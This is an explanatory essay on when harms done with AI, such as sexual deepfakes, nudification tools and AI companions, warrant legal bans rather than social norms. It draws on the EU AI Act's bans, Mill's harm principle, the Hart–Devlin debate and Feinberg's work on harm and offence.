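# When AI harms call for prohibition and when they call for social norms

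## What a ban is and what the alternatives are

A legislature can ban a harmful act and punish those who commit it, or it can leave the matter to injured people who sue for compensation, to schools, professions and companies, or to the disapproval of neighbours and friends. AI raises this choice for many practices, including fake sexual images of real people, deceptive political videos and chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer for lawmakers, counts over 1,200 AI bills introduced by American state legislators in 2025. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about where the law should stop long before AI, often using pornography and gambling as examples.

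A school case shows the range of controls. *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026) reports that two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, used AI to make about 350 fake nude pictures of at least 59 girls under 18. Such pictures are sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered sexual images, videos or recordings of an identifiable real person. A nudification tool is an app, site or model that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images.

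Pennsylvania treated the matter as a crime. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*, the boys admitted to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, for making abuse material, and to conspiracy and a lesser offence. The juvenile court ordered probation, community service and $12,000 in restitution to the victims.

That prosecution dealt with the boys, not with whoever supplied the software. Minnesota has a statute that forbids companies to provide nudification tools. In September 2026 a federal judge denied a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block it, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). If such a law had covered the Lancaster boys' suppliers, the boys might have found no working tool, or they might have found one abroad.

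Victims can also sue. Thirteen Lancaster girls and 18 parents have sued the school and ten AI companies that they have not yet identified. According to Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), they allege that the school failed to report or properly investigate an anonymous tip in November 2023, and that the boys were still making images in May 2024. A civil claim matters most when prosecutors do not bring charges. In Westfield, New Jersey, a girl sued the classmate who had made a fake nude of her, and she criticised the police in her complaint for failing to protect her and other girls, according to TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024). A lawyer who has acted against a victim's classmate in New Jersey and against the maker of ClothOff, a nudification tool, told Indicator that the facts in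 such suits are very hard to establish. Some of the claims rest on federal child pornography statutes, so people invoke their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

A school can act sooner than any court, but it can also punish the wrong child. At a middle school in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, the principal doubted that fake nudes of a 13-year-old girl and her friends existed. When the girl saw a classmate showing one on the school bus, she attacked a boy, and the school removed her for more than ten weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that the sheriff's department charged two boys but not the girl. The school board later let her return but kept the expulsion on her record, according to KPEL. Banerji (2026) reports in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that many teachers and principals know little about deepfakes, and that experts want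 schools to write policies specifically on deepfakes.

Pupils reach the software through services that private companies control. India Weekly reports that ClothOff was available through bots on the messaging service Telegram, which is why a New Jersey girl suing the tool's developer has named Telegram as a nominal defendant. A messaging service can delete such bots, and an app store can refuse to list such an app, without a court order.

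Finally, classmates can discourage boys from making these pictures. A boy who makes them usually wants an audience, and in Lafourche Parish some pupils passed the pictures on. If the other pupils instead refused to look and told him that he had done something contemptible, he would lose much of the reward.

### What a ban can forbid

A prohibition, or ban, is a legal rule, backed by state penalties, that forbids an act, a product, a design feature or access by a class of people. The target determines who must obey the ban and what the authorities must prove.

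A ban on an act applies to the person who does it. In October 2026 an Australian court sentenced a man who had made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl, the first sentence under the country's federal deepfake laws. He avoided jail, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). This kind of ban leaves the software on sale and is usually enforced after someone has been harmed.

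Minnesota's law bans a product. It binds the supplier and can apply before there is a victim. It is hard to decide which products the law covers, since a general image generator can make both nude fakes and holiday cards.

A ban on a design feature is narrower than a ban on a whole product, because the product may stay on the market without the feature. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, forbids AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot company can comply by changing how its chatbot behaves.

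Lawmakers can also ban a product for one group of people, most often children. The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors but still let adults use them. To tell who is a child, companies subject to such a rule have to check adults' ages too.

Possession is an unusual act to ban because the offender need not do anything with the thing possessed. In February 2025, the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. Such a ban allows the police to act before anyone makes an image. It also requires them to look at what people keep on their own devices, so legislators tend to reserve it for the most serious material.

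The state can enforce a ban with criminal penalties or regulatory fines. To impose criminal penalties, a prosecutor must prove guilt to a high standard, and the court can then impose a sentence and a criminal record. An agency or a court can impose regulatory fines without a criminal conviction. These fines usually fall on companies and can be very large. Minnesota's statute is civil, but it is still a ban because it forbids companies to supply the tool.

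Under civil liability, an injured person sues, and the court may order the defendant to pay compensation or to stop. Liability on its own often doesn't outlaw harmful conduct, so a company may go on selling a risky product if it is willing to pay for the injuries. *Mapping AI Policy* places liability between prevention and response, because it compensates people after they are harmed, while the threat of claims gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. The primer also notes that victims bear the harm first and then have to seek redress through proceedings that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. Compensation some years later is a poor substitute for preventing a 14-year-old's picture from circulating in the first place.

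### Rules that the state does not enforce

A social norm is a shared rule of conduct that people enforce on each other through disapproval, praise or exclusion, and on themselves through guilt. No one in particular makes it. It exists when enough members of a group expect certain conduct of each other and react when someone departs from it. Norms can govern conduct that no court could realistically examine, such as laughing at a picture on someone else's phone. They can also encourage harmful conduct, as when a group admires the boy who made the picture.

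A professional code is a set of rules that a profession makes for its members and enforces by discipline or loss of standing. For example, a bar association can discipline a lawyer who files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented. In the more organised professions the sanction is severe, since a member who loses a licence loses a livelihood. But a code applies only to members of the profession, and people can build a nudification tool without a licence. School rules are similar in that an institution makes them for its own members, and the heaviest sanction is expulsion.

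Much of what is called AI ethics lacks even that sanction. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, describes the many sets of AI principles that companies, governments and industry associations have issued, most of them since 2016. They largely agree on human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. Their drafters spent far less effort on how to put them into practice. Chesterman adds that several of the principles, including accountability and privacy, amount to asking AI companies to obey laws that most countries already have. A set of principles that no one enforces is best understood as an attempt to start a norm.

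A gatekeeper is a private firm, such as an app store, a payment company or a model host, that can refuse a service to others. The firm writes the rules in its terms of service and enforces them itself by removing the app, stopping the payments or deleting the model. It can do this within hours and across borders. The people affected have no vote on the rules and often no real appeal, and the firm may change its position when its commercial interests change.

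The market also restrains companies without any rule, because customers who dislike a product stop buying it and the company loses revenue. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests that market pressure alone may be enough for some harms as consumers learn to judge AI products better. It is unlikely to be enough when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. The boy who uses a nudification tool gets what he wanted, and the girl in the picture can't put pressure on the company by leaving because she isn't a customer. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and Chesterman lists protection against externalities among the standard reasons for regulating. Another reason on Chesterman's list is unrelated to markets. For example, the law forbids racial discrimination even where discriminating would be efficient by some measure.

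### The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Most governments have so far relied on guidelines and recommendations for AI, but the European Union chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the fullest existing list of outright AI bans. Its original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The table condenses the text of Article 5 from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

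| Point | What the Act forbids | Limits of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions | Only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to |
| (b) | Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The same harm condition |
| (c) | Social scoring, that is, rating people over time by their behaviour or personality | Only where the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated setting |
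| (d) | Predicting that a particular person will commit a crime | Only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building face recognition databases from internet or CCTV images | Only where the collection is untargeted |
| (f) | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain lawful |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data remains lawful |
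| (h) | Police use of live face recognition and similar systems in public places | Exceptions for certain missing persons and victims, grave threats and suspects in serious crimes |

Few of these entries forbid a technology as such. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but a therapist may use a similar emotion recognition system on a patient. The ban on live face recognition covers only its use by or for the police, and a company may still sell the system. Crime prediction is lawful when it concerns places rather than people, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the list by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The database rule in point (e) comes closest to outlawing a kind of tool, but even that rule includes the purpose of the scraping in its definition.

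Lawmakers ban purposes rather than technical abilities because the same ability often has both good and bad uses, and banning it would remove both. A ban on a purpose keeps the good uses, but authorities must then establish what a system is for or what it did to people. Each ban applies only when all the conditions in its entry are met. Most systems that fall under an exception are classed as "high-risk" under the Act and are lawful subject to safeguards.

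The Union could have allowed some of these practices only with the consent of the people affected. Neuwirth and Migliorini considered that alternative in *Unacceptable Risks in Human-AI Collaboration*, when the draft list had only four entries. They thought consent was too weak a protection because people routinely give up their privacy for trivial reasons such as convenience.

Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement action a year after the bans took effect, and describes responsibility for enforcement as scattered among many bodies. The list of bans is therefore better evidence of what European lawmakers consider intolerable than of what a ban achieves. An amendment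 on nudification tools extends the list from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Law and norms together

A country that bans something usually keeps its other controls. Pennsylvania could not apply its criminal law to the Lancaster images until someone spoke up, and pupils' willingness to speak up depends on whether they think it is decent or disloyal. A ban can also influence the other controls. A school may write a rule in response to a new offence, an app store may drop a product that has become illegal, and some pupils may come to see something they thought was a prank as abuse.

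A ban needs a justification that disapproval does not, because it uses the force of the state to impose one rule on everyone, including people who disagree with it or who would have done no damage. The question is which harms done with AI warrant a ban, what exactly the law should then forbid, and which harms are better left to norms, codes, liability, gatekeepers or the market.

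## Harm to others as the test for a ban

The best-known test for whether a state may ban something is the harm principle, the view that coercing people is justified only to prevent harm to others. Its classic statement is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that a person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not reason enough to force him to do something or to stop. Other people may argue with him, plead with him or try to persuade him, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for refusing. Mill applied the principle only to adults, since he thought society must protect children from their own actions as well as from other people.

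### Public opinion can coerce too

Mill applied the principle to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to legal penalties. He thought society could be more tyrannical than many governments, because disapproval reaches further into the details of life and is harder to escape. People therefore may not simply turn to disapproval whenever a ban would go too far. Suppose a grown man spends his evenings talking to a chatbot he calls his girlfriend, and neglects no one by doing so. Under Mill's principle, the state may not stop him, nor may his neighbours organise a campaign to shame him into stopping.

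Mill distinguished punishment from the natural results of other people's low opinion of a man. The man's friends may tell him he is wasting his life, stop visiting him, and warn others if they think his example will do damage. In doing so they use their own freedom to choose their company, and Mill accepted that the man might suffer badly as a result. But they may not make his life unpleasant to punish him, and they may avoid him but have no right "to parade the avoidance".

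This line is hard to apply because it depends on what people intend, not on how much the man suffers. If fifty acquaintances drop him, each for their own reasons, he may end up lonelier than if a stranger mocks him online. A warning can also become a punishment nobody planned when thousands of people repeat it. But people who publish his chats, urge others to join in or write to his employer are clearly doing much more than avoiding him.

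Mill let public opinion punish some conduct that the law should leave alone. Someone who hurts others or shows them too little consideration, without violating their established rights, may be "justly punished by opinion, though not by law". A son who secretly has a chatbot answer his lonely mother's letters might be an example. Mill also accepted disapproval as a substitute for law where conduct does injure others but legal control would cause greater evils than it prevented. His principle therefore supports social norms against many inconsiderate or harmful uses of AI, but not shaming people for uses that affect only themselves.

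### Wolfenden and the Hart–Devlin debate

In 1954 the British government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. By then the courts were sending over a thousand men a year to prison for homosexual acts, according to UK Parliament's *Wolfenden Report*. In 1957 the committee recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. It wanted to keep prostitution itself legal but drive it off the streets, because soliciting in public offended ordinary citizens. Its reasoning was close to Mill's. It wrote that there must remain "a realm of private morality and immorality" that is "not the law's business".

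The judge Patrick Devlin attacked this reasoning in a lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959). He defended legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid conduct because it is immoral, even if it harms no one. His main critic, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963).

Devlin first argued from existing English law, which did not accept the victim's consent as a defence to murder. If the law existed only to protect individuals, he argued, a man who wanted to die could give up its protection. He concluded that the law must be upholding a moral principle, the sanctity of life. But paternalism, the wish to protect people from their own bad decisions, would also explain the rule. Hart also insisted that existing law and opinion cannot settle what the law ought to be. He distinguished "positive morality", the morality a group actually shares, from "critical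 morality", the general principles by which anyone can judge that shared morality. Some societies have punished association between white and black people and thought it right to do so, but their belief does not settle whether they were justified.

Devlin's main argument starts from the premise that a society consists partly of shared ideas about how to live. Monogamy, for instance, came to England with Christianity, but by 1959 it was part of the structure of English society and bound non-Christians too. Hart found it plausible that every society needs some shared morality. But according to Feinberg's *Social Philosophy*, Hart denied that a society is identical with the morality it has at a given moment. If it were, any change in moral beliefs would count as destroying the society, yet a society can exchange one moral code for another and carry on.

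Devlin's next premise is that a society disintegrates when its members stop observing a common morality. He added that a loosening of moral bonds is often the first stage of collapse. This is a claim about history, and Hart asked for evidence of it but thought none could be found. Devlin also argued, more concretely, that one man who gets drunk at home every night may hurt only himself, but a country where half the population did so would be in trouble. That is a good reason to worry about drunkenness on such a scale, but it is an argument from harm, so it doesn't support punishing acts that would remain harmless however many people did them.

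Devlin concluded from these premises that a society may use the law to protect whatever its existence depends on. In his view, it may punish vice to protect its morality, just as it punishes treason to protect its government, and no theory can set limits to this power in advance. Hart replied that a society's right to preserve itself depends on what kind of society it is and what steps it takes, and that one devoted to the cruel persecution of a minority might be better dissolved than preserved. Feinberg rejects the comparison with treason because subversion means changing a government by forbidden methods, such as assassination or bribery, when lawful ones are available, and morality has no constitution or legislature. A person who lives openly by unpopular convictions and argues for them is using about the fairest method there is of changing moral beliefs, while a state that jails that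 person is using force instead of argument.

The courts soon showed what legal moralism could mean in practice. In 1961 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man named Shaw for conspiring to corrupt public morals by publishing a directory of prostitutes. As Hart describes the ruling, prosecutors had only to show that people had agreed to do or say something that a jury thought might lead someone morally astray, so nobody could know beforehand what the offence covered.

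Devlin himself wanted lawmakers to be cautious. He thought they should count as immoral only what any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to condemn unanimously after discussion. Even then, they should not punish a practice merely because most people disliked it. They should respect privacy as far as possible and be slow to act on new moral questions, because the indignation might fade within a generation and leave a law that was hard to repeal. This last point applies well to AI. Many people find romance with a chatbot repellent, but they have had only a few years to think about it, so even a follower of Devlin should hesitate to ban it because of that reaction.

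Lacey (2022) reports in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won the debate with Devlin outright, but that well over half the contributors to a 2013 journal issue marking the anniversary of Hart's book preferred Devlin. Hart has the stronger argument on disintegration, for which Devlin gave little evidence. But Devlin was right that the criminal law needs moral judgements, and even the most careful modern definition of harm includes one.

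### What counts as harm

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defines harming a person as setting back their interests and also wronging them, which means violating their rights. Interests are things in which a person has a real stake, such as health, property or reputation. Edwards notes in *Harm Principles* (2015) that distress and irritation do not by themselves set back an interest. Feinberg dealt with serious offence under a separate principle.

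A person can suffer a setback without being wronged. Suppose a translator loses most of her clients to a rival who uses AI and charges a fifth of her price. The setback is severe if she loses her home, but she had no right to keep those clients, and the rival only offered them a better bargain. Mill discussed the same kind of loss in crowded professions and competitive examinations, and concluded that society should step in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. It would be fraud if the rival had told clients that human translators did all the work. If an AI company had trained its model on her translations without permission, she might have a complaint about the copying. Competition alone does not justify banning AI translation, though the state can still help her with unemployment pay or retraining.

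A person can also be wronged without any clear setback to their interests. Suppose a man promises to read and comment on the manuscript of a friend's novel. He has a chatbot write the comments, and they are better than his own would have been. The friend never finds out, and the novel improves. He has wronged her by breaking a promise and deceiving her, but it is hard to name an interest of hers that has suffered. If other friends learn of it, they may well think less of him, and their disapproval is a sufficient response.

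Critics doubt that the definition can settle which bans are justified. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, calls the principle an empty vessel into which advocates pour whatever values they already hold. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has claimed that it collapsed once every side in disputes such as the one over pornography learned to argue from harm. These critics are partly right, since people who disagree about rights will disagree about harm. But under the definition, anyone who proposes a ban must still identify the people who suffer, the interest that is set back and the right that is violated. That will be difficult for someone who wants to outlaw AI-written poetry because it cheapens the culture.

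Much of the conduct that legislators consider banning only risks causing harm, and Feinberg offered several maxims for assessing such risks. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify a ban, and the more probable it is, the less grave it needs to be. Legislators must then weigh this combination of gravity and probability against the value of the conduct to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. The more valuable the conduct, the more risk it is reasonable to accept.

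Some software can copy a person's voice from a recording. A swindler can use it to phone a grandmother in her grandson's voice and ask for money. A patient who has lost the power of speech can use it to talk in something like their old voice. A ban on all voice copying would stop both uses, while a ban on impersonating people to obtain money would stop the fraud without preventing anything of value. Feinberg's maxims favour the narrower ban. They are less helpful when the same use carries both grave risk and great value, because Feinberg did not say how much value justifies a given risk.

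### Several principles under one name

People who say that they accept the harm principle may disagree about what it requires. Edwards separates the versions by asking two questions.

Mill thought that a ban is legitimate only if it is meant to prevent harm to others. Feinberg thought that preventing harm is always a good reason for a criminal law, but that preventing serious offence can be a good reason too. A legislator who follows Feinberg can therefore support some bans that Mill's principle excludes.

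The other question is what has to be connected with harm. It could be the banned act, in which case legislators ask whether the act itself hurts anyone. It could be the ban, in which case they ask whether the ban would probably reduce harm. Or it could be the legislators' purpose, as in Mill's wording.

Whether an act is harmful and whether banning it would prevent harm are separate questions. A ban may make a harmful practice more harmful if it makes the practice more attractive or leaves it to unscrupulous suppliers. A ban on harmless acts may also prevent harm. Edwards discusses a man who enters a stranger's house, naps in the bed and leaves without a trace. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that this case refutes the harm principle, because the man has harmed nobody but has plainly committed a wrong that the law may punish. Edwards replies that it refutes only the version of the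 principle that requires the banned act itself to be harmful. If the law allowed harmless trespass, more people would try it, some of them would find the owner at home, and other owners would spend money on locks or feel less at ease in their houses. A ban on all trespass probably prevents that harm.

For AI, the version of the harm test that considers a ban's effects is more useful than the version that considers each forbidden act, because it makes legislators look at what would happen after the law took effect. For example, a law might forbid making fake recordings of a candidate during an election campaign. Some of those recordings would fool nobody, and each of them counts against the law under the version about acts. Legislators who consider the ban's effects would ask instead whether it would reduce the number of deceived voters, and whether another measure would do so with fewer drawbacks.

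### Why harm does not settle the matter

Mill warned that although only harm can justify interference, it does not always do so. Criminal law also does harm. Prison can leave people traumatised or addicted, and their families suffer too. A failed prosecution can ruin an innocent person. Some people also give up lawful activities that too closely resemble the forbidden one. If a legislature banned nudification tools in vague terms, a company that made virtual fitting rooms for clothes shops might abandon them. Edwards calls the criminal law a clumsy tool because legislators cannot control who will suffer from it, and some people who do not deserve to suffer almost certainly will.

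So legislators must also compare a ban with every other way of preventing the same harm. For Edwards, an alternative rules out a ban only if it is better all things considered. A government could prevent some harms by sending part of the population to a labour camp, but that is no argument against a criminal law. If an advertising campaign would prevent the harm at much less cost, for example, the government should choose the campaign. A ban, unlike the campaign, can publicly condemn a serious wrong, but that advantage may not be enough.

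Legislators must also compare the ban with doing nothing. Edwards points out that adding up the harm on each side may not be enough. The state itself inflicts the harm of punishment, partly on purpose, whereas it only fails to prevent the harm that criminals do. If that difference matters morally, a ban could be wrong even if it prevented somewhat more harm than it caused.

These comparisons answer the common objection that nearly any ban would prevent some harm. A ban on picking daisies would spare a few people back pain and allergic reactions, but it would be far out of proportion to that benefit. Bans also face limits that don't depend on how much harm they prevent. They must respect rights such as privacy and free expression, and their wording must make clear what they forbid. Many theorists add that the law should make something a crime only if it is morally wrong, because convicting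 someone publicly declares that they have done wrong.

### Harm that passes through another person's choice

Much of the harm done with AI depends on a choice by someone other than the developer. In the Lancaster school case, the harm occurred only because two boys decided to use the software on the girls' photographs. Legal theorists call harm remote when one person's act leads to it only through a further event, such as another person's decision. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, whose work Edwards discusses, think the state may ban such acts only where it can hold the first person responsible for the eventual harm.

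Some limit of this kind is essential because, as Mill observed, almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier. If possible misuse were enough to justify a ban, a government could forbid kitchen knives and cameras.

Mill's example was the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly forbid anyone to make or sell it. But poisons also have useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers falls on honest buyers too. Mill therefore looked for rules that would burden honest buyers little. The seller could put a warning on the label and record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Without a prescription, a third person might also have to witness the sale. A poisoner could still buy poison, but would find it much harder to use it undetected. Mill rejected a rule that every buyer must have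 a doctor's certificate, because it would always make the poison expensive and sometimes make it unobtainable.

Such rules may well prevent harm, but punishing the people who break them must also be fair. The criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner object that punishing someone to prevent possible harm treats that person as a mere means. Edwards replies that it need not, provided the law punishes only people who have done wrong and deserve punishment. Anyone who defends such rules on this basis must therefore explain why it is wrong to supply something that another person will misuse.

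A ban on a nudification tool is easy to explain because the developer built the tool for the use that wrongs people. If the developer also advertises it for use on classmates and charges for each picture, the developer plans to make money from customers' misuse. In a similar case, Mill could not decide whether the law might punish the keeper of a gambling house while the gambler went free. He thought gambling concerned only the gambler, so the keeper was promoting something the law had to allow. That difficulty does not arise when the customer's own act wrongs someone else.

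A general image generator is more like poison, because both have mostly innocent uses. Its developer knows that some customers will misuse it, but a camera manufacturer knows the same about cameras, and this general knowledge does not make either responsible for what a customer does. Unlike the camera manufacturer, however, the developer of an online generator can refuse certain requests and keep a record of others. If these precautions are cheap and effective, a developer who omits them acts wrongly, and the law may require them.

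The law may require precautions even from a developer whose product would have been safe without them. Edwards gives the example of an expert driver who speeds on an empty road and endangers no one. Bad drivers often think they are good ones, so a general speed limit might slow them down when a rule against dangerous driving alone would not. If the limit saves lives and is only a small burden on experts, they ought to obey it too. AI developers may likewise overrate the safety of their own products. Requiring all of them to test for certain kinds of misuse before release can be fair to the careful ones, as long as the tests are not too burdensome.

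Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, are the hardest case. Once the files are public, the developer can no longer refuse requests or keep a record of them, and users may remove the model's safeguards. Arguably, the developer is less responsible for later misuse because it no longer controls the model, but it could also be held responsible for choosing to give up that control. A fair rule would make developers answer for misuse that they could have foreseen at release and prevented with reasonable precautions, such as leaving abusive images out of the training data. They should not answer for everything that a determined stranger later does with the model. If no precaution would work, legislators have to use Feinberg's maxims to weigh the gravity and likelihood of foreseeable misuse against the value of releasing the model.

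## Pornography, offence and images of no real person

Campaigners who wanted the law to suppress pornography once argued mainly that it was immoral, but by the end of the twentieth century they argued mainly that it did harm. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, found the same change in American disputes over prostitution, drugs and drinking. If advocates can find harm in almost anything, the harm principle rules out very few bans, so it matters what harm the opponents of pornography could show.

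### Three disputes about harm

In 1977 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Bernard Williams to review the laws on obscenity and film censorship. Nearly all its witnesses put their case in terms of harm, as McGlynn and Ward note in *Would John Stuart Mill have Regulated Pornography?* (2014). The gravest allegation was that pornography led men to commit sexual crimes. In its 1979 report, the committee pointed to the lack of evidence for this and proposed to abolish the obscenity laws and allow a ban only where harm was beyond reasonable doubt. According to Cowen, in *Millian Liberalism and Extreme Pornography*, this would have left a criminal ban only on material whose makers had physically injured someone or exploited underage performers. Shops could have sold the rest to adults, out of public view. The campaigner Mary Whitehouse called the report a "pornographer's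 charter". Parliament never adopted the whole scheme, but it restricted indecent public displays in 1981.

The American writer Andrea Dworkin and law professor Catharine MacKinnon drafted an ordinance that treated pornography as discrimination against women. Indianapolis adopted a version in 1984 that defined pornography as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures or words. Supporters said pornography harmed women whom producers forced to perform, women whose attackers copied what they had seen, and women in general, because it taught people to regard them as inferior. They cited women's testimony about abuse and laboratory experiments on how violent pornography affected men's attitudes and aggression. The ordinance relied on lawsuits and city agency orders rather than prosecution, but an order could stop a seller from distributing a work, so the ordinance worked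 as a ban.

A federal appeals court struck the ordinance down in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985). Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, but wrote that this "simply demonstrates the power of pornography as speech". Racist propaganda and television also shape what people believe, and the American constitution still protects them. The city had also taken sides by allowing works that presented women as equals, however explicit, and banning those that presented them as enjoying humiliation. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1986 without giving reasons.

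Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *R v. Butler* (1992), which concerned a man who sold and rented hard-core videos in Winnipeg. The Criminal Code forbade the "undue exploitation of sex". The judges held that moral disapproval alone could not justify this limit on expression, but that preventing harm to society, and to women in particular, could. Under their ruling, explicit sex combined with violence would almost always fall under the ban. Degrading or dehumanising sex would if it created a substantial risk of harm, and other explicit material would usually be lawful unless its makers had used children. The judges conceded that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be impossible to prove, but thought it enough that Parliament had a reasoned fear of harm. Eight years later the same court found that customs officers enforcing the obscenity rules had unfairly singled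 out a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver.

All three bodies faced uncertain research on how pornography affects viewers. They reached different conclusions largely because they disagreed about how certain a harm must be and whether harm counts when it works by changing people's minds.

### Did the harm principle collapse?

Harcourt argues that Mill, Hart and Feinberg treated harm as a threshold, so showing that conduct harmed nobody was normally enough to rule out a ban. The threshold excludes nothing once advocates can point to serious harm in practically every kind of conduct that people used to call immoral. Harcourt's opening example is Chicago, where neighbourhoods voted in the late 1990s to close their bars and liquor shops. The mayor defended the closures by citing home values and children, and denied that he wanted to bring back prohibition.

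Opponents of prohibition also appeal to harm. Reformers who once described smoking marijuana as a victimless crime later emphasised the damage done by the war on drugs. The dispute is then about which harm is greater, and Harcourt says the harm principle offers no guidance on that. Feinberg largely conceded this, writing that the legislator must compare conflicting interests by "using his own fallible judgment".

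But Harcourt describes his article as a study of legal rhetoric, and his evidence concerns what advocates say. People can allege harm without being able to prove it. He returned to his thesis in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle Redux* (2013), which is about same-sex marriage, but that dispute is a good counterexample. At a 2009 hearing, a federal judge in California asked the lawyer defending the state's ban how same-sex marriage would harm the procreative purpose he attributed to marriage. The lawyer said he did not know, and the judge struck down the ban the following year.

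Harcourt has shown that the principle does less than many liberals hoped, but he has not refuted it. Under the principle, supporters of a ban must prove a harm, but there is no fixed standard of proof and no method for comparing proven harms. The Williams Committee's standard was too strict as a general rule, because governments are often right to act on much weaker proof when the possible harm is grave and the restriction is light. The Canadian standard was too loose, because a legislature can form a reasoned fear about nearly anything that influences people. Feinberg's maxims for weighing risks lead to a standard between the two.

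### Mill on both sides

Mill published nothing on pornography, even though Parliament passed an Obscene Publications Act in 1857, while he was working on *On Liberty*. Most later writers have assumed that he would have opposed regulation. McGlynn and Ward disagree. They point out that he never defined harm or said what to do when one person's liberty conflicts with another's.

Their best evidence comes from the cases at the end of *On Liberty*. Mill accepted laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could show that they had the means to support a family. He also thought that someone who had once committed violence while drunk could later be punished just for getting drunk. In both cases the law would act before any new harm was done. If the risk of harm was enough to justify legal restrictions for Mill in these cases, they argue, it could also justify restricting some kinds of pornography,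 especially given his commitment to women's equality. Supporters of this view use the term "cultural harm" for what they see as pornography's role in creating a society that takes sexual violence less seriously.

Cowen replies that Mill's examples concern people with special duties, above all parents. That is true of the marriage laws but not of the drunkard, who might attack anyone. But the drunkard is a poor model for a general ban, because Mill would have restricted him only after a conviction for violence. By the same reasoning, a court might forbid a particular sex offender from owning violent pornography, but the state could not forbid everyone else. Mill also ridiculed the idea that each of us has a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought. A ban that rests only on cultural harm comes close to assuming such a right.

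Cowen also argues that laws like Britain's 2008 ban on possessing "extreme pornography" tend to punish sexual minorities for the crimes of other people. The banned material includes obscene and explicit images of acts that appear to threaten someone's life, whether the acts are real or staged. Cowen counts over a thousand prosecutions a year. In 2012 prosecutors charged Simon Walsh, an aide to the mayor of London, over photographs of consensual acts at a private party he had attended. The jury acquitted him after experts testified that the acts were relatively safe, but the trial had already exposed his private life and derailed his career. The Canadian customs officers' treatment of the Vancouver bookshop also supports Cowen's argument.

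Cowen's reading of Mill is the more convincing one on private possession. But Mill treated selling alcohol differently from drinking it, because a seller deals with the public. His principle therefore allows more regulation of how companies produce, advertise and sell pornography than of what adults keep at home.

### Offence in public and in private

Some people object to pornography because they do not want to see it, without claiming that it injures them. Feinberg thought the law could sometimes protect them. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he defended an offence principle, which holds that preventing serious offence is a good reason for a ban even when nobody suffers harm. He used "offence" to mean an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or shame, that one person wrongfully causes in another.

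Feinberg asks readers to imagine riding a bus, late for an appointment, while passengers in the next seats do one revolting thing after another. Nobody is injured, and the reader could get off and walk. Most people would still think the law may forbid some of this behaviour.

Legislators should first ask how serious the offence is, which depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how many ordinary people would feel it and how easily people can avoid it. Offence that people knowingly seek out does not count. Legislators then have to weigh the offence against the value of the conduct, both to the person who engages in it and to the public. They should also consider whether that person could do the same thing elsewhere, and whether the aim was to upset people.

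An explicit poster opposite a bus stop does badly on these tests. Commuters see it every morning, many of them find it disgusting, and they can avoid it only by waiting elsewhere. The advertiser could sell the same pictures inside a shop. A social media service that puts explicit AI images into the feeds of people who have not asked for them does much the same.

The tests give a different result for a man who looks at the pictures at home. Nobody else sees them, so only the thought that he is looking can offend anyone. Feinberg did not deny that such feelings can be deep, but the man has not imposed anything on the people who have them. If their distress were enough to justify a ban, a majority could outlaw any private habit, religion or friendship by disliking it strongly enough. The offence principle therefore supports limits on public display, but not a ban on private use.

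### Children, age checks and the levels of scrutiny

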